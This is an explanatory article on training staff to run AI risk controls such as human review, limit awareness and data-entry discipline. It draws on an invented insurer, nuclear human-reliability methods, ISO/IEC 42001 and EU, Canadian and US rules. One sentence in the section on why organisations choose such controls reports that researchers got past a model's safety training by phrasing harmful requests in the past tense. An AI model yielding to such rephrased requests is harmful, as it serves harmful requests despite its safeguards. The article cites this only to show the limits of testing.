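# Training People to Operate AI Risk Controls

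## Why AI risk controls so often depend on people

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) adopt measures against the harm it could do, and many of those measures depend on people to carry them out. Staff may have to read the system's answer before acting on it, keep certain work away from the system, or leave customers' medical records out of it. Training people to operate AI risk controls is the part of AI risk management that prepares staff for these tasks. Much of the thinking behind it comes from older fields such as nuclear power, where analysts were estimating the odds of human error long before people had to check a chatbot's answers.

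### From a risk to what is left of it

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines a risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. (NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is now revising the AI Risk Management Framework that contains this chapter.) An organisation first assesses its risks, then decides for each one whether to drop the activity, accept the risk, pass it to another party by contract, or reduce it. The measures that reduce a risk are called *controls*, and the *treatment plan* records which controls apply to which risk, who runs them and when they start.

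ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, has the same basic structure. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), a national edition with identical text, lists risk assessment and risk treatment next to each other in its planning requirements. The treatment clause, quoted in the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*, requires an organisation to identify every control its chosen treatment needs and check them against the standard's annex for omissions.

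The example from here on is an invented insurer, and all of its figures are invented too. The company buys an AI assistant that reads each claim and recommends paying it, referring it to a specialist or denying it. In the assessment, the risk team records that a wrong recommendation could leave a customer without money the company owes. The treatment plan includes a control for this risk. From the launch date, a claims handler will review every recommendation before the decision goes out, and the head of claims is responsible for making sure this happens. Handlers will still miss some wrong recommendations. The risk that remains is the *residual risk*, which NIST, following an ISO guide, defines as the risk remaining after treatment. When the head of claims signs the plan, the company can only forecast the size of that risk. The actual size depends on how well handlers review claims once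 the work has become routine.

### Three controls that need someone to act

Some controls work without anyone's attention, such as software that blocks every payment above a set amount. A *people-dependent control* lowers the risk only if a person acts correctly. Three of these are common with AI systems.

*Human oversight* means that a person reviews the system's output or actions and can correct, reject or stop them. Say the assistant recommends denying a claim for a burst pipe. The handler opens the policy, finds that the exclusion the assistant cited applies only to empty houses, and pays the claim.

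*Limit awareness* means that users know which tasks and cases the system handles badly, and act on that knowledge. For example, a handler who knows that the assistant often makes mistakes on claims where two policies overlap works those claims by hand. People do not pick up this knowledge through common sense. NIST warns that they may assume AI systems work well in all settings, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that the versatility of large language models can create an illusion of universal competence. How hard a task is for a person is also a poor guide to whether a system can do it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", meaning that a system can manage a hard task and fail one that looks simpler. An assistant that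 can parse a forty-page policy may still add up three invoices incorrectly.

Organisations tend to think first of the confidentiality half of *data-entry discipline*: users keep restricted data out of the system. The Cloud Security Alliance describes how StackAware, a company that uses ChatGPT, handled the risk that its information might resurface in answers to other customers. Company policy tells employees and contractors to opt out of model training as far as possible. StackAware also uses a version of ChatGPT that disables training on user inputs. This setting works even when somebody forgets to opt out, provided they use the company account.

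The other half is input quality, which means entering the data the system needs, accurately and completely. Suppose a customer's cover began on 1 April and the pipe burst on 3 April, but the handler types 3 March. The assistant recommends denial, which is correct given the date entered. A reviewer who sees the same wrong date will probably agree. The two halves can also conflict. A handler who has been taught only about confidentiality may remove medical details that are needed to judge an injury claim.

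### Why organisations choose them

Most organisations that use AI did not build it. EU law calls the body that develops or supplies a system the provider and the body that uses it the deployer. A deployer usually cannot change the model it has bought and often knows little about it. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that they leave much of this undisclosed. Developers, in turn, often have no information about how their customers will use the system, and NIST points out that a deployer may fail to notice that its own use carries risks the developer never considered. A deployer does control its own staff and procedures, so its risk controls tend to depend on them.

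A second reason is that nobody can list all of a system's errors in advance. Bengio and colleagues write that testing before release cannot anticipate every failure because the uses are too varied. In one case they cite, researchers got past a model's safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A person with good judgement might stop an error that an automatic filter misses because nobody thought to describe it, though this seems to depend on what the person has been told to look for.

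Controls that depend on people are also quicker to introduce. A manager can write "check all outputs before use" into a policy in an afternoon, while a change to the software may take months and require a supplier's consent. For some uses, the law requires human oversight. These reasons explain why such controls are so common in treatment plans, even though safety engineers generally rank them below changes to the system itself.

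*Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph on unpredictable errors, two paragraphs up, came out garbled. It should read: "A person with good judgement might stop one that nobody described, provided that the person knows roughly what a wrong recommendation looks like."*

### What an untrained reviewer does to the numbers

For errors that only a review can catch, the residual risk comes down to a multiplication:

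errors that pass = outputs × AI error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

The insurer handles 10,000 claims a month, and the assistant gets 4% of them wrong, or 400. (These numbers are again invented.) The risk team assumed that handlers would catch 90% of the assistant's errors and miss 40. If handlers catch only 50%, they miss 200, five times as many as planned. In both cases, the model is the same and the log shows 10,000 completed reviews. To get back to 40 without improving the review, the insurer would have to cut the assistant's error rate from 4% to 0.8%.

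A handler without training could end up at the lower figure because the recommendations come with fluent reasons, 96 in every 100 are right, and approval takes one click. Someone who approves everything unread will agree with the correct answer 96% of the time, and may look competent to a manager who checks only overall accuracy. ISO/IEC 42001, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". The intended result here is to catch errors, and a handler who has never seen what the assistant's errors look like may catch very few, which would leave the control largely ineffective.

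Among the other controls, good input lowers the error rate, and so does limit awareness, which keeps the worst cases away from the assistant. The formula leaves out confidentiality because a leaked medical record does harm whether or not the recommendation was right. It also treats all errors equally, so wrongly refusing a family the cost of a new roof counts the same as a small overpayment.

### Leaning on the system too much, or too little

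People make mistakes because of *automation bias* as well as lack of knowledge. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it, which leads people to act on wrong advice and overlook problems the system fails to flag. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. Training might change these attitudes, but it would do little to reduce the effort, which depends on how many steps a correction takes.

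*Over-reliance* means accepting output that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it is a behaviour, distinct from trust. Their example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole in it despite having the expertise to reject it. A handler may also distrust the assistant and still approve its recommendations in order to finish by five, so even if a survey shows that training made staff more sceptical, they may not be catching more errors.

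*Under-reliance*, the opposite failure, is rejecting output that is right. People may do this because they overrate their own ability or remember an earlier mistake by the machine. Of the insurer's 10,000 recommendations, 9,600 are right. If newly suspicious handlers overturn 5% of those, they create 480 wrong decisions, more than the 400 errors the assistant made. Training that teaches only suspicion could therefore leave the insurer's customers worse off than no review would.

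### How nuclear safety puts a number on training

Nuclear safety analysts have long had to estimate how often an operator will fail at a task. One of their methods is SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in its 2005 form as Gertman and colleagues (2005), *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*. The analyst starts from a basic error probability: 0.01 for diagnosis, which covers all the thinking in a task, and 0.001 for action, such as turning a dial. The analyst then multiplies it by a number for each of eight circumstances that make error more or less likely. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, set out the 2005 values, among them these:

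| Circumstance | Level | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and training | Low | ×10 | ×3 |
| Experience and training | Nominal (ordinary) | ×1 | ×1 |
| Experience and training | High | ×0.5 | ×0.5 |
| Available time | Barely adequate | ×10 | ×10 |
| Available time | Inadequate | failure certain | failure certain |
| Displays and controls | Missing or misleading | ×50 | ×50 |
| Work processes | Poor | ×2 | ×5 |

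If all other conditions are ordinary, low training raises the chance of a wrong diagnosis from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and high training lowers it to 1 in 200. Under this method, bringing a novice up to standard therefore reduces the chance of error far more than training a competent operator to a high level.

The evidence for these multipliers is weaker than their neat values suggest. Boring and Blackman trace many of them to tables in an older handbook and the rest to other methods or to expert judgement. In the 1995 version, the tenfold penalty for low training also applied to actions, but the developers later cut the penalty for actions to three, based on judgement. Boring and Blackman say the approach does not guarantee valid estimates. The insurer can't use the numbers directly either, because its handlers miss 10% of errors in the plan, and ten times that would be all of them. It can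 still treat training as a condition that affects the error rate, and write down the level of training it assumes.

The definition of "low" experience or training carries over too. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) starts with a threshold of less than six months, but tells analysts not to treat it as a firm rule. Training may also count as low if it leaves out the situation in question, if the simulator behaves differently from the plant, or if practice is too infrequent to maintain the skill. By that standard, a handler with ten years in claims and a general course on AI could still rate low for spotting this assistant's mistakes. The guidance also lists watching a plant that appears to be running normally as a case where training may fall short, which is similar to reviewing recommendations that are nearly always right.

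### What training cannot supply

SPAR-H analysts rate time, information and management separately from training, because too little time or bad information can outweigh good training. A highly trained operator with misleading instruments has a 25% chance of a wrong diagnosis (a base rate of 0.01, multiplied by 0.5 for the training and 50 for the instruments), compared with 10% for a poorly trained operator with sound instruments. When time is inadequate, analysts treat failure as certain at any level of skill.

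A shortage of time is the easiest to check for. Suppose the insurer has five handlers, each working 150 hours a month, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing 10,000 claims would take about 1,670 hours, but the team has only 750. The handlers will skim, however well they were trained. Whaley and colleagues also note that performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of continuous monitoring, so handlers need breaks and rotation.

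A lack of authority is harder to see from outside. A handler may spot a wrong denial and let it stand because overturning it needs a manager's signature, or because the team's targets count every overturned recommendation as a delay. SPAR-H analysts include management support and policy, and even retaliation against staff who raise concerns, in work processes. Handlers may also lack information. If the screen shows the assistant's recommendation without the policy wording, the handler has nothing to check it against. If the provider has never disclosed where the system fails, the insurer must find out for itself before it can teach anyone.

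In practice, these causes can be hard to separate. *Dynamicizing SPAR-H*, a later paper on the method, observes that experience and training affect how long a task takes as well as how often it goes wrong, so a team that seems to lack time may partly lack practice. The insurer could separate the causes with a small trial in which a few handlers review claims containing known errors, with the complete file, as much time as they want and explicit permission to overrule the assistant. If they still miss the errors, they probably need training. If they catch errors in the trial but miss them in their normal work, the insurer should first check whether they normally have the information, time and authority they need.

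## What standards and laws require

Several standards and laws require organisations to train the people who work with AI, and organisations may have to prove to an auditor or regulator that they have complied. These documents are not evidence that training works, because none of them includes a comparison of trained and untrained staff. The requirements differ a good deal. A general course on AI may satisfy one rule, while another requires reviewers who know a particular system and have the power to overrule it.

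### ISO/IEC 42001: from the treatment plan to the training record

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but an organisation can pay an outside body to certify that it conforms, and some customers ask for the certificate. Three of its clauses matter most for training.

Clause 6.1.3, on risk treatment, requires the organisation to choose its controls, explain in a "statement of applicability" why it included or left out each one, and write a treatment plan. Management must then approve the plan and accept the residual risk. Clause 7.2, on competence, requires the organisation to work out what competence people need if their work affects how its AI performs, make sure they have it, and keep evidence. If the organisation takes action to fill a gap, it must also check whether the action worked. Clause 7.3, on awareness, requires people to know the AI policy, how they help make the management system effective,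 and the consequences of not conforming.

Clause 7.2 can apply to work that the treatment plan creates, although it does not mention the plan. Once the insurer's plan requires handlers to review every recommendation, reviewing becomes work that affects how the AI performs, so the insurer has to decide what a competent reviewer must be able to do. For example, a reviewer might need to be able to check a cited exclusion against the policy wording. Awareness is separate from competence, because a handler may be good at spotting misapplied exclusions and still believe that review is optional on busy days.

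Clause 7.2 accepts education and experience as well as training, so the insurer could give the reviews to specialists who already have the skill.

An auditor would probably pick one risk and follow it through the files, asking for:

- the treatment plan, with the control, its owner and management's acceptance of the residual risk;
- the written competence requirement for reviewers;
- records showing that the handlers on last month's rota met the requirement before they started reviewing;
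- the insurer's evaluation of its training, and anything it changed as a result;
- a conversation with a handler about the AI policy and the purpose of the review.

The evaluation is the hardest of these to do well, and the standard does not specify a method. An auditor might accept a ten-question quiz, even though handlers who miss half of the assistant's errors could all pass it. The insurer would still have a complete file. A stricter auditor could cite clause 9.1, under which the organisation decides what to monitor and measure, and ask why the insurer does not measure how many errors its handlers catch.

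NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, has a similar provision, Govern 2.2, under which staff and partners should receive AI risk management training "to enable them to perform their duties and responsibilities" in line with the organisation's policies and agreements. Including partners matters to an insurer that sends some claims to an outside contractor. NIST's table matching the framework to the final draft of the ISO standard pairs Govern 2.2 with only the competence clause. It lists the awareness clause beside Govern 2.1, which is about making roles and responsibilities clear.

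Map 3.4 is closer to what a reviewer needs. It calls for organisations to define, assess and document how operators become proficient with a system's performance and trustworthiness. An organisation that followed only Govern 2.2 could run a course on risk policy and never assess whether anyone can operate the system. Measure 1.2 calls for regular checks on whether existing controls are effective. NIST's table links it to system testing and impact assessment but not to competence, which seems to be an omission when the control is a person reviewing output.

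### The EU's literacy duty, before and after July 2026

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act sets a training duty for providers and deployers of all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. It has applied since 2 February 2025. Its original wording, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm.

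The EU rewrote the article in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

| | Original Article 4 | Article 4 since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, "to their best extent" | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |
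| Level for each person | "Sufficient", with no definition | No duty to guarantee any specific level for any individual |
| What to consider | Staff's knowledge, experience, education and training; the context of use; the people affected | The same |
| Public bodies | No duty in this article | The Commission and member states must support employers' efforts; the Commission must publish practical examples |

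The change may be smaller than it looks. The words "to their best extent" already made the old duty one of effort, although *EU AI Act Article 4* (Clemens, 2026) repeats a description of the change as a move from a duty about results to a duty about means. The European Commission's guidance had also been mild. Its 2025 answers to common questions, *AI Literacy*, said that employers did not have to measure what staff knew or obtain certificates, and that an internal record of training was enough. The new text does establish that a regulator can no longer treat an employee's poor knowledge as a breach in itself, though an employer that does nothing still breaks the rule.

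Those answers, written for the old article, are more specific about what training should cover. At a minimum, an employer should give its people a general understanding of AI, consider whether it is a provider or a deployer and what risks its systems pose, and base its measures on that analysis. The Commission warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. Employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements should be told that it can hallucinate, or make things up. A person who reviews output needs skills suited to the particular system, and even a degree in AI is not always enough. Under this reading, the insurer's handlers would need more than a general talk on chatbots.

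Employers looking for a model to copy can consult a public collection of more than 40 AI literacy programmes from companies and public bodies, described in the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The Commission checks the entries for transparency and reliability but does not evaluate the programmes, and copying one does not create a presumption of compliance.

National authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since August 2026. The Commission said in its 2025 answers that a penalty might be more likely where a lack of training or guidance was proven to have led to an incident, and Clemens reports that the Commission kept this point when it updated the answers on 27 July 2026. Similarly, the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if harm results, and recommends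 keeping good records. An employer may therefore not have to defend its training until something has gone wrong. An attendance list would show that a handler took the course, but not whether the course covered the kind of error that caused the harm.

### The dispute over softening Article 4

The package of changes to the Act that the Commission first proposed, in November 2025, went further than the final law. Arthur Cox's *Digital Package on Simplification*, a law firm's summary, explains that it would have moved responsibility for AI literacy from companies to the Commission and the member states. According to a draft recital in a Council of the EU document, the reasons were that a general duty was ineffective, because one solution did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and that the duty added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms.

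The final law keeps the duty on companies and drops the claim that a general duty is ineffective. Its recital says that a stringent obligation to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit all companies. The European Parliament and Council also argue that literacy should be a strategic priority for firms whatever the law requires. The case against a stringent obligation has some force, because a two-person design studio and a hospital do not need the same training, and a small firm that is unsure what "sufficient" means may pay for a certificate that nobody requires.

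Opponents wanted employers to keep the responsibility. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended keeping the duty on providers and deployers and adding any new task for public authorities to it. AI Campus, a German learning platform that teaches AI skills and so has an interest in the outcome, welcomed the decision to adjust the article rather than remove it in *EU AI Act* (2026). The think tank interface notes in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* that organisations still struggle to interpret AI literacy and put it into practice. A duty that no longer mentions a sufficient level may give them even less guidance.

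The disagreement depends on whether a general duty changes what employers teach, and the recital does not settle it. It refers to data on the compliance burden but gives no figures, and it includes no evidence on whether staff behaved differently under the old rule. If the Commission's lenient guidance meant that employers needed no tests or certificates, the rule probably imposed little burden but also put little pressure on them to teach anything useful.

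### Stricter duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's duties for systems it classes as high-risk are much closer to the work of a reviewer. The two main groups of high-risk systems are AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and pricing life and health insurance for individuals, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The insurer's assistant for burst-pipe claims does not match any use on the list, so Article 4 may be the only training duty in the Act that applies to it. Recommending health insurance premiums for individual applicants is on the list, so if the insurer also bought a system for that, three articles would divide the work between the provider and the insurer.

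| Article | Who must act | What it requires | Controls it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Instructions covering accuracy, limits, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, input data | Limit awareness, data-entry discipline |
| 14 | Provider | A system that people can understand, overrule and stop | Human oversight |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support; suitable input data | Human oversight, data-entry discipline |

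Article 13 should give deployers some of the information they often lack about a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, part of its online edition of the Act, the instructions must give the accuracy a deployer can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that affect it. When appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. If the provider knows that the premium system is less accurate for applicants with rare illnesses, the insurer should be able to read this in the instructions and include it in training, but the instructions will not cover weaknesses the provider never found.

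The European Commission's *Article 14* names automation bias and requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on its output. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, decide not to use it, reverse it, and interrupt the system. The provider can build some of the measures into the software and leave others to the deployer. But awareness of automation bias is a weaker aim than resistance to it. A provider might point to an on-screen warning, but an underwriter could read that warning every morning and still approve whatever premium appears below it.

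The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to ensure that overseers have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Training alone does not meet this requirement, because a trained underwriter may still lack the authority to change a premium. The article does not define support or mention time, but a sensible reading would include enough time to do the reviews.

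Article 26 also requires deployers that control the input data to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This covers part of the quality side of data-entry discipline, while confidentiality falls mainly under data protection law. Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. If the logs record both the system's recommendations and the underwriters' decisions, the insurer could use them to see how often its underwriters overrule the system, but it would still need to know which recommendations were wrong.

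The 2026 amendment postponed these three articles without changing their wording. They will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council explain that technical standards and national authorities were not ready for the earlier start. For regulated products, the Commission can also limit some requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

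Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a provider sells the first unit of a premium-setting system before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties do not apply to that system, even for an insurer that buys a copy in 2029. The exemption may not last long, because software tends to change. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes.

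### Canada and the United States: training tied to the system

Two governments have written rules for their own use of AI that link training more closely to what a system does. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. A department first answers a questionnaire that places the system on one of four impact levels, based on how serious and reversible its effects are.

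In the 2019 text, the training requirement rises with the level. Level I has no training requirement. Level II requires documentation on the system's design and functions, and level III also requires staff to complete training courses. Level IV requires recurring courses and a way for the department to verify that people have completed them. The Treasury Board has revised the directive several times since, so a department should work from the current table.

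US Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to federal agencies in April 2025, applies a single threshold, setting minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that operators of such a system have enough training to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the product and how the agency uses it. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put the minimum practices in place, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them in particular cases.

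The American rule specifies what training must cover more exactly than the Canadian scale does, so a general course on AI would not be enough for a benefits officer who reviews an AI system's recommendations. The Canadian scale is more exact about how much training is needed, setting out when documents are enough and when staff need courses. Even at Canada's highest level, though, the check is only on completion, so a department could verify that every officer finished the course each year without learning whether any of them can recognise a wrong recommendation.

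### What AI developers commit to

The leading AI laboratories publish their own safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In 2025, these dealt mainly with testing models for dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a model needs before release. Staff training was a comparatively minor subject.

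The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes somewhat closer. It is a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models commit to assigning clear responsibility for managing severe risks, giving those responsible adequate resources, and promoting a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is that staff understand the company's safety framework and know how to raise concerns, which in ISO terms is closer to awareness than to competence.

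These commitments also concern the developers' own employees. They don't cover a claims handler at an insurer that buys a product built on one of the developers' models, so her employer is still responsible for training her.

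## Working out what to teach from a system's risks

An employer that accepts the duty to train its staff still has to decide what to teach them. It can buy a general course on AI, or work out what each person named in its risk treatment plan must be able to do. The nuclear industry has long taken the second approach, basing training on what each job requires. Its method suits AI controls fairly well, although AI models change much faster than reactors.

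### A method from nuclear power

Nuclear regulators call this method the systems approach to training. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed it in February 1984 as an alternative to setting fixed education and experience requirements for each job. An NRC history traces the method to the US Department of Defense. The International Atomic Energy Agency took a similar view, and one of its guidebooks calls training based solely on experience inappropriate for nuclear power. The NRC's 1993 regulation, *Training and qualification of nuclear power plant personnel*, requires plants to use this approach to develop training for nine kinds of staff, from shift supervisors to chemistry technicians. The regulators' support seems to rest more on professional judgement than on experiments.

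The NRC's *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, a draft guide for inspectors from July 2026, divides the work into analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation. An adaptation for AI risk controls has seven steps:

1. List every control in the treatment plan.
2. Mark the controls that work only if a person acts.
3. For each of these, name the role, the cue to act, the correct action and the acceptable miss rate.
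4. Find out what people in that role cannot yet do.
5. Write practice cases from the system's own errors.
6. Set a pass standard.
7. Name the events that trigger retraining.

### From a control to a task

The first two steps are quick. An automatic block on large payments needs no training. If the software only flags a suspicious claim, someone has to respond to the flag, so this control goes on the list.

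The third step takes longer because treatment plans tend to describe controls too loosely to teach. A trainer cannot tell what to teach from "Handlers will exercise appropriate oversight." According to the NRC guide, a task should have one action verb, one object, a clear beginning and end, and a result that an observer can see or measure. "Compare the exclusion the assistant cites with the policy wording" meets these criteria, but "Stay alert to AI errors" does not, because a supervisor cannot see whether a handler is alert.

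A learning objective in the guide consists of a condition, an action and a standard. In one of its examples, a plant running at full power starts to lose coolant (the condition), and the trainee must start the safety injection system (the action), following the emergency procedure and within a set number of minutes (the standard). For an AI control, the cue is the condition, and the acceptable miss rate is part of the standard.

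The acceptable miss rate should come from the treatment plan. The insurer's forecast assumed that handlers would miss 10% of the assistant's 400 monthly errors, but the insurer does not have to apply that figure to every kind of error. Suppose 100 of the 400 are wrong denials, which do the most harm, and the head of claims will accept missing five of them. The limit for wrong denials is then 5%, and handlers can miss 35 of the other 300, or about 12%, without exceeding the total of 40. Handlers will not meet a limit of zero for long, though managers may want to set one. If a single miss would be intolerable, the insurer needs a different kind of control.

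The NRC guide recommends that several people do this analysis together, including staff who hold the job, their supervisors and trainers, because even an expert working alone will usually leave something out. For example, a handler might point out that the policy wording opens in a separate window and takes two minutes to load, a detail that a manager writing the task list could easily miss. The guide also advises new plants against reusing task lists from earlier reactor designs, because irrelevant tasks on those lists lead to unnecessary lessons. An insurer that copies another company's AI course also risks teaching staff things they don't need.

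Automation makes the analysis harder because operators in automated plants do less by hand and spend more time supervising, so a list of visible actions no longer captures what they need to know. The guide recommends analysing their thinking as well, and including tasks such as interpreting a system's output. Reviewing a recommendation is an extreme case, because the only visible action may be one click. To find out what the job involves, a trainer could sit beside a skilled handler and ask which page she opens first and what made her doubt a particular denial.

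### What people cannot yet do

Some tasks don't need a course. Plants traditionally select tasks for training by difficulty, importance and frequency, and leave out the easy ones. At the insurer, a line in the written procedure could explain how to record an overturned recommendation, but checking a denial is difficult and important enough to need formal training.

Each of the insurer's five handlers sees 2,000 recommendations a month, but only about 20 of them are wrong denials. Handlers therefore get little practice at finding errors even though they review recommendations every day, which is a reason to repeat their training.

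A small trial with known errors can show whether handlers need training and, if so, what kind. One handler may miss a wrong denial because she does not know that an exclusion applies only to empty houses. She needs an explanation. Another may know the rule but be unable to find the clause in a forty-page policy, in which case he needs practice. The NRC guide tells plants to check for faulty equipment, inadequate procedures and workforce attitudes before they treat poor performance as a training problem.

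The guide also lets plants exempt people from parts of a programme if they justify the exemption in terms of the learning objectives. A specialist who already passes the denial cases could skip the lesson on them, but long service alone would not be enough.

### The insurer's training table

The table below applies the third and fifth steps to five of the insurer's controls. All the limits are invented.

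| Control | Who acts, and on what cue | Correct action | Acceptable miss rate | Practice cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of denials (human oversight) | Handler, when the assistant recommends denial | Check the cited exclusion against the policy; overturn the denial if it does not apply | 5% of wrong denials | Denials that customers reversed on appeal, mixed with sound ones |
| Handwritten forms (limit awareness) | Intake clerk, when dates or amounts are in handwriting | Send the claim to a handler to work without the assistant | 2% of such forms | Forms the assistant misread, mixed with typed forms |
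| Overlapping policies (limit awareness) | Handler, when a second policy covers the same loss | Work the claim without the assistant | 5% of such claims | Claims the assistant charged to the wrong policy |
| Medical records (data-entry discipline) | Handler, when an injury claim arrives with records attached | Enter the approved injury summary; leave the records in the secure file | 0.1% of such claims | Files that mix necessary details with restricted ones |
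| Loss dates (data-entry discipline) | Intake clerk, when the date is missing, incomplete or contradicted by another document | Ask the customer before running the assistant | 2% of such claims | Claims that give only a month, or two different dates |

Intake clerks need only two of these lessons. They never see a recommendation, so a course on checking AI output would teach them nothing about their part in the controls.

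The medical records lesson has to include details that belong in the system, or handlers will learn to leave the injury fields blank. The limit of 0.1% is too strict for a test to confirm, because a handler would have to process about 3,000 practice files without a mistake before the insurer could be 95% confident that she met it. The insurer would do better to have software block the records and to train people for what it lets through.

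### What a general course supplies

In February 2026 the US Department of Labor released a framework for AI literacy training. The framework sets no new rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Agency Pushes Employers to Better Train Workers on AI Use* (2026). It lists five areas for a general course: how AI works, what people use it for, how to direct it, how to evaluate its output and how to use it responsibly. For example, workers should learn that a system's output can sound confident and still be wrong, and that they should check it against trusted sources and keep sensitive data out of the system.

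A general course can teach the insurer's claims handlers that a wrong answer can come with fluent reasons. Handlers who understand this will see why the review exists, and the trainer will not have to explain it again in each lesson. The course also helps staff who use a chatbot to draft emails, which the treatment plan for the claims assistant would not cover.

It leaves out nearly everything in the table. "Check against trusted sources" is sound advice, but a handler who follows it still won't know which exclusion the assistant tends to misapply or where the policy limits that exclusion. She also needs to know which injury details she may enter, which "Protect sensitive information" doesn't specify. A general course can't teach a clerk that handwritten amounts cause trouble, because they may not cause trouble in another insurer's system. The Department of Labor acknowledges that employers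 may need to define the specific skills and depth of knowledge for each role.

Research on warnings also gives a reason to spend some training time on the particular system's errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people respond to wrong AI answers. General warnings that a system can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, on limited evidence. The review does not show that general courses fail, because a one-line warning covers much less than a course.

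### Choosing which failure patterns to teach

A *failure pattern* is a describable kind of case on which a system errs unusually often, such as handwritten forms. People can remember only a few, so a trainer has to choose. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for this:

coverage = the pattern's errors ÷ all the system's errors

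error ratio = wrong cases within the pattern ÷ right cases within the pattern

Suppose the insurer receives 200 handwritten forms a month, and the assistant gets 80 wrong and 120 right. Coverage is 80 ÷ 400, or 20%. The error ratio is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67, so the assistant fails on 40% of these forms. If clerks keep all 200 away from the assistant, a fifth of its errors disappear, but handlers have to process by hand 120 claims that it would have got right.

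High coverage alone can be misleading. Suppose the insurer also gets 2,000 claims a month above €5,000, and the assistant gets 160 of them wrong. Coverage is 40%, twice as high as for handwriting, but the error ratio is only 160 ÷ 1,840, or about 0.09. A rule to distrust the assistant on large claims would be wrong for more than nine in ten of them.

Stringham and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 for the error ratio, which means at least one wrong answer in three. They stress that the right cut-off depends on the use. In medical diagnosis, one error in four might be worth teaching, and for a highly accurate system even a low ratio can reveal where its rare errors occur. The claims assistant is right 96% of the time, so its overall ratio is about 0.04. A pattern with a ratio of 0.25 would be about six times that, which could be worth teaching if the errors were wrong denials.

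Neither measure accounts for what people already do. If clerks have always sent handwritten forms to a colleague because they don't trust the scanner, a lesson on handwriting will change little. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, dealt with this by first recording when untrained people relied on an AI system. Their software then searched for kinds of cases where people would have got more answers right by relying on the system either more or less. The insurer could do something similar by comparing its patterns with the errors that handlers missed in their trial cases.

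It also has to find the patterns. Customer appeals show only the errors somebody noticed and contested, and a customer who was overpaid is unlikely to complain. Having specialists rework a random sample of closed claims is slower but gives a more representative picture of the errors. AI can help sort them. When Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o a set of wrong answers and asked what they had in common, its descriptions often came close to the known patterns. The more elaborate method from Mozannar and colleagues never scored above 3.25 on a five-point scale of agreement, and descriptions that scored about 3 often left out important details. A specialist should therefore read the cases behind any pattern software proposes.

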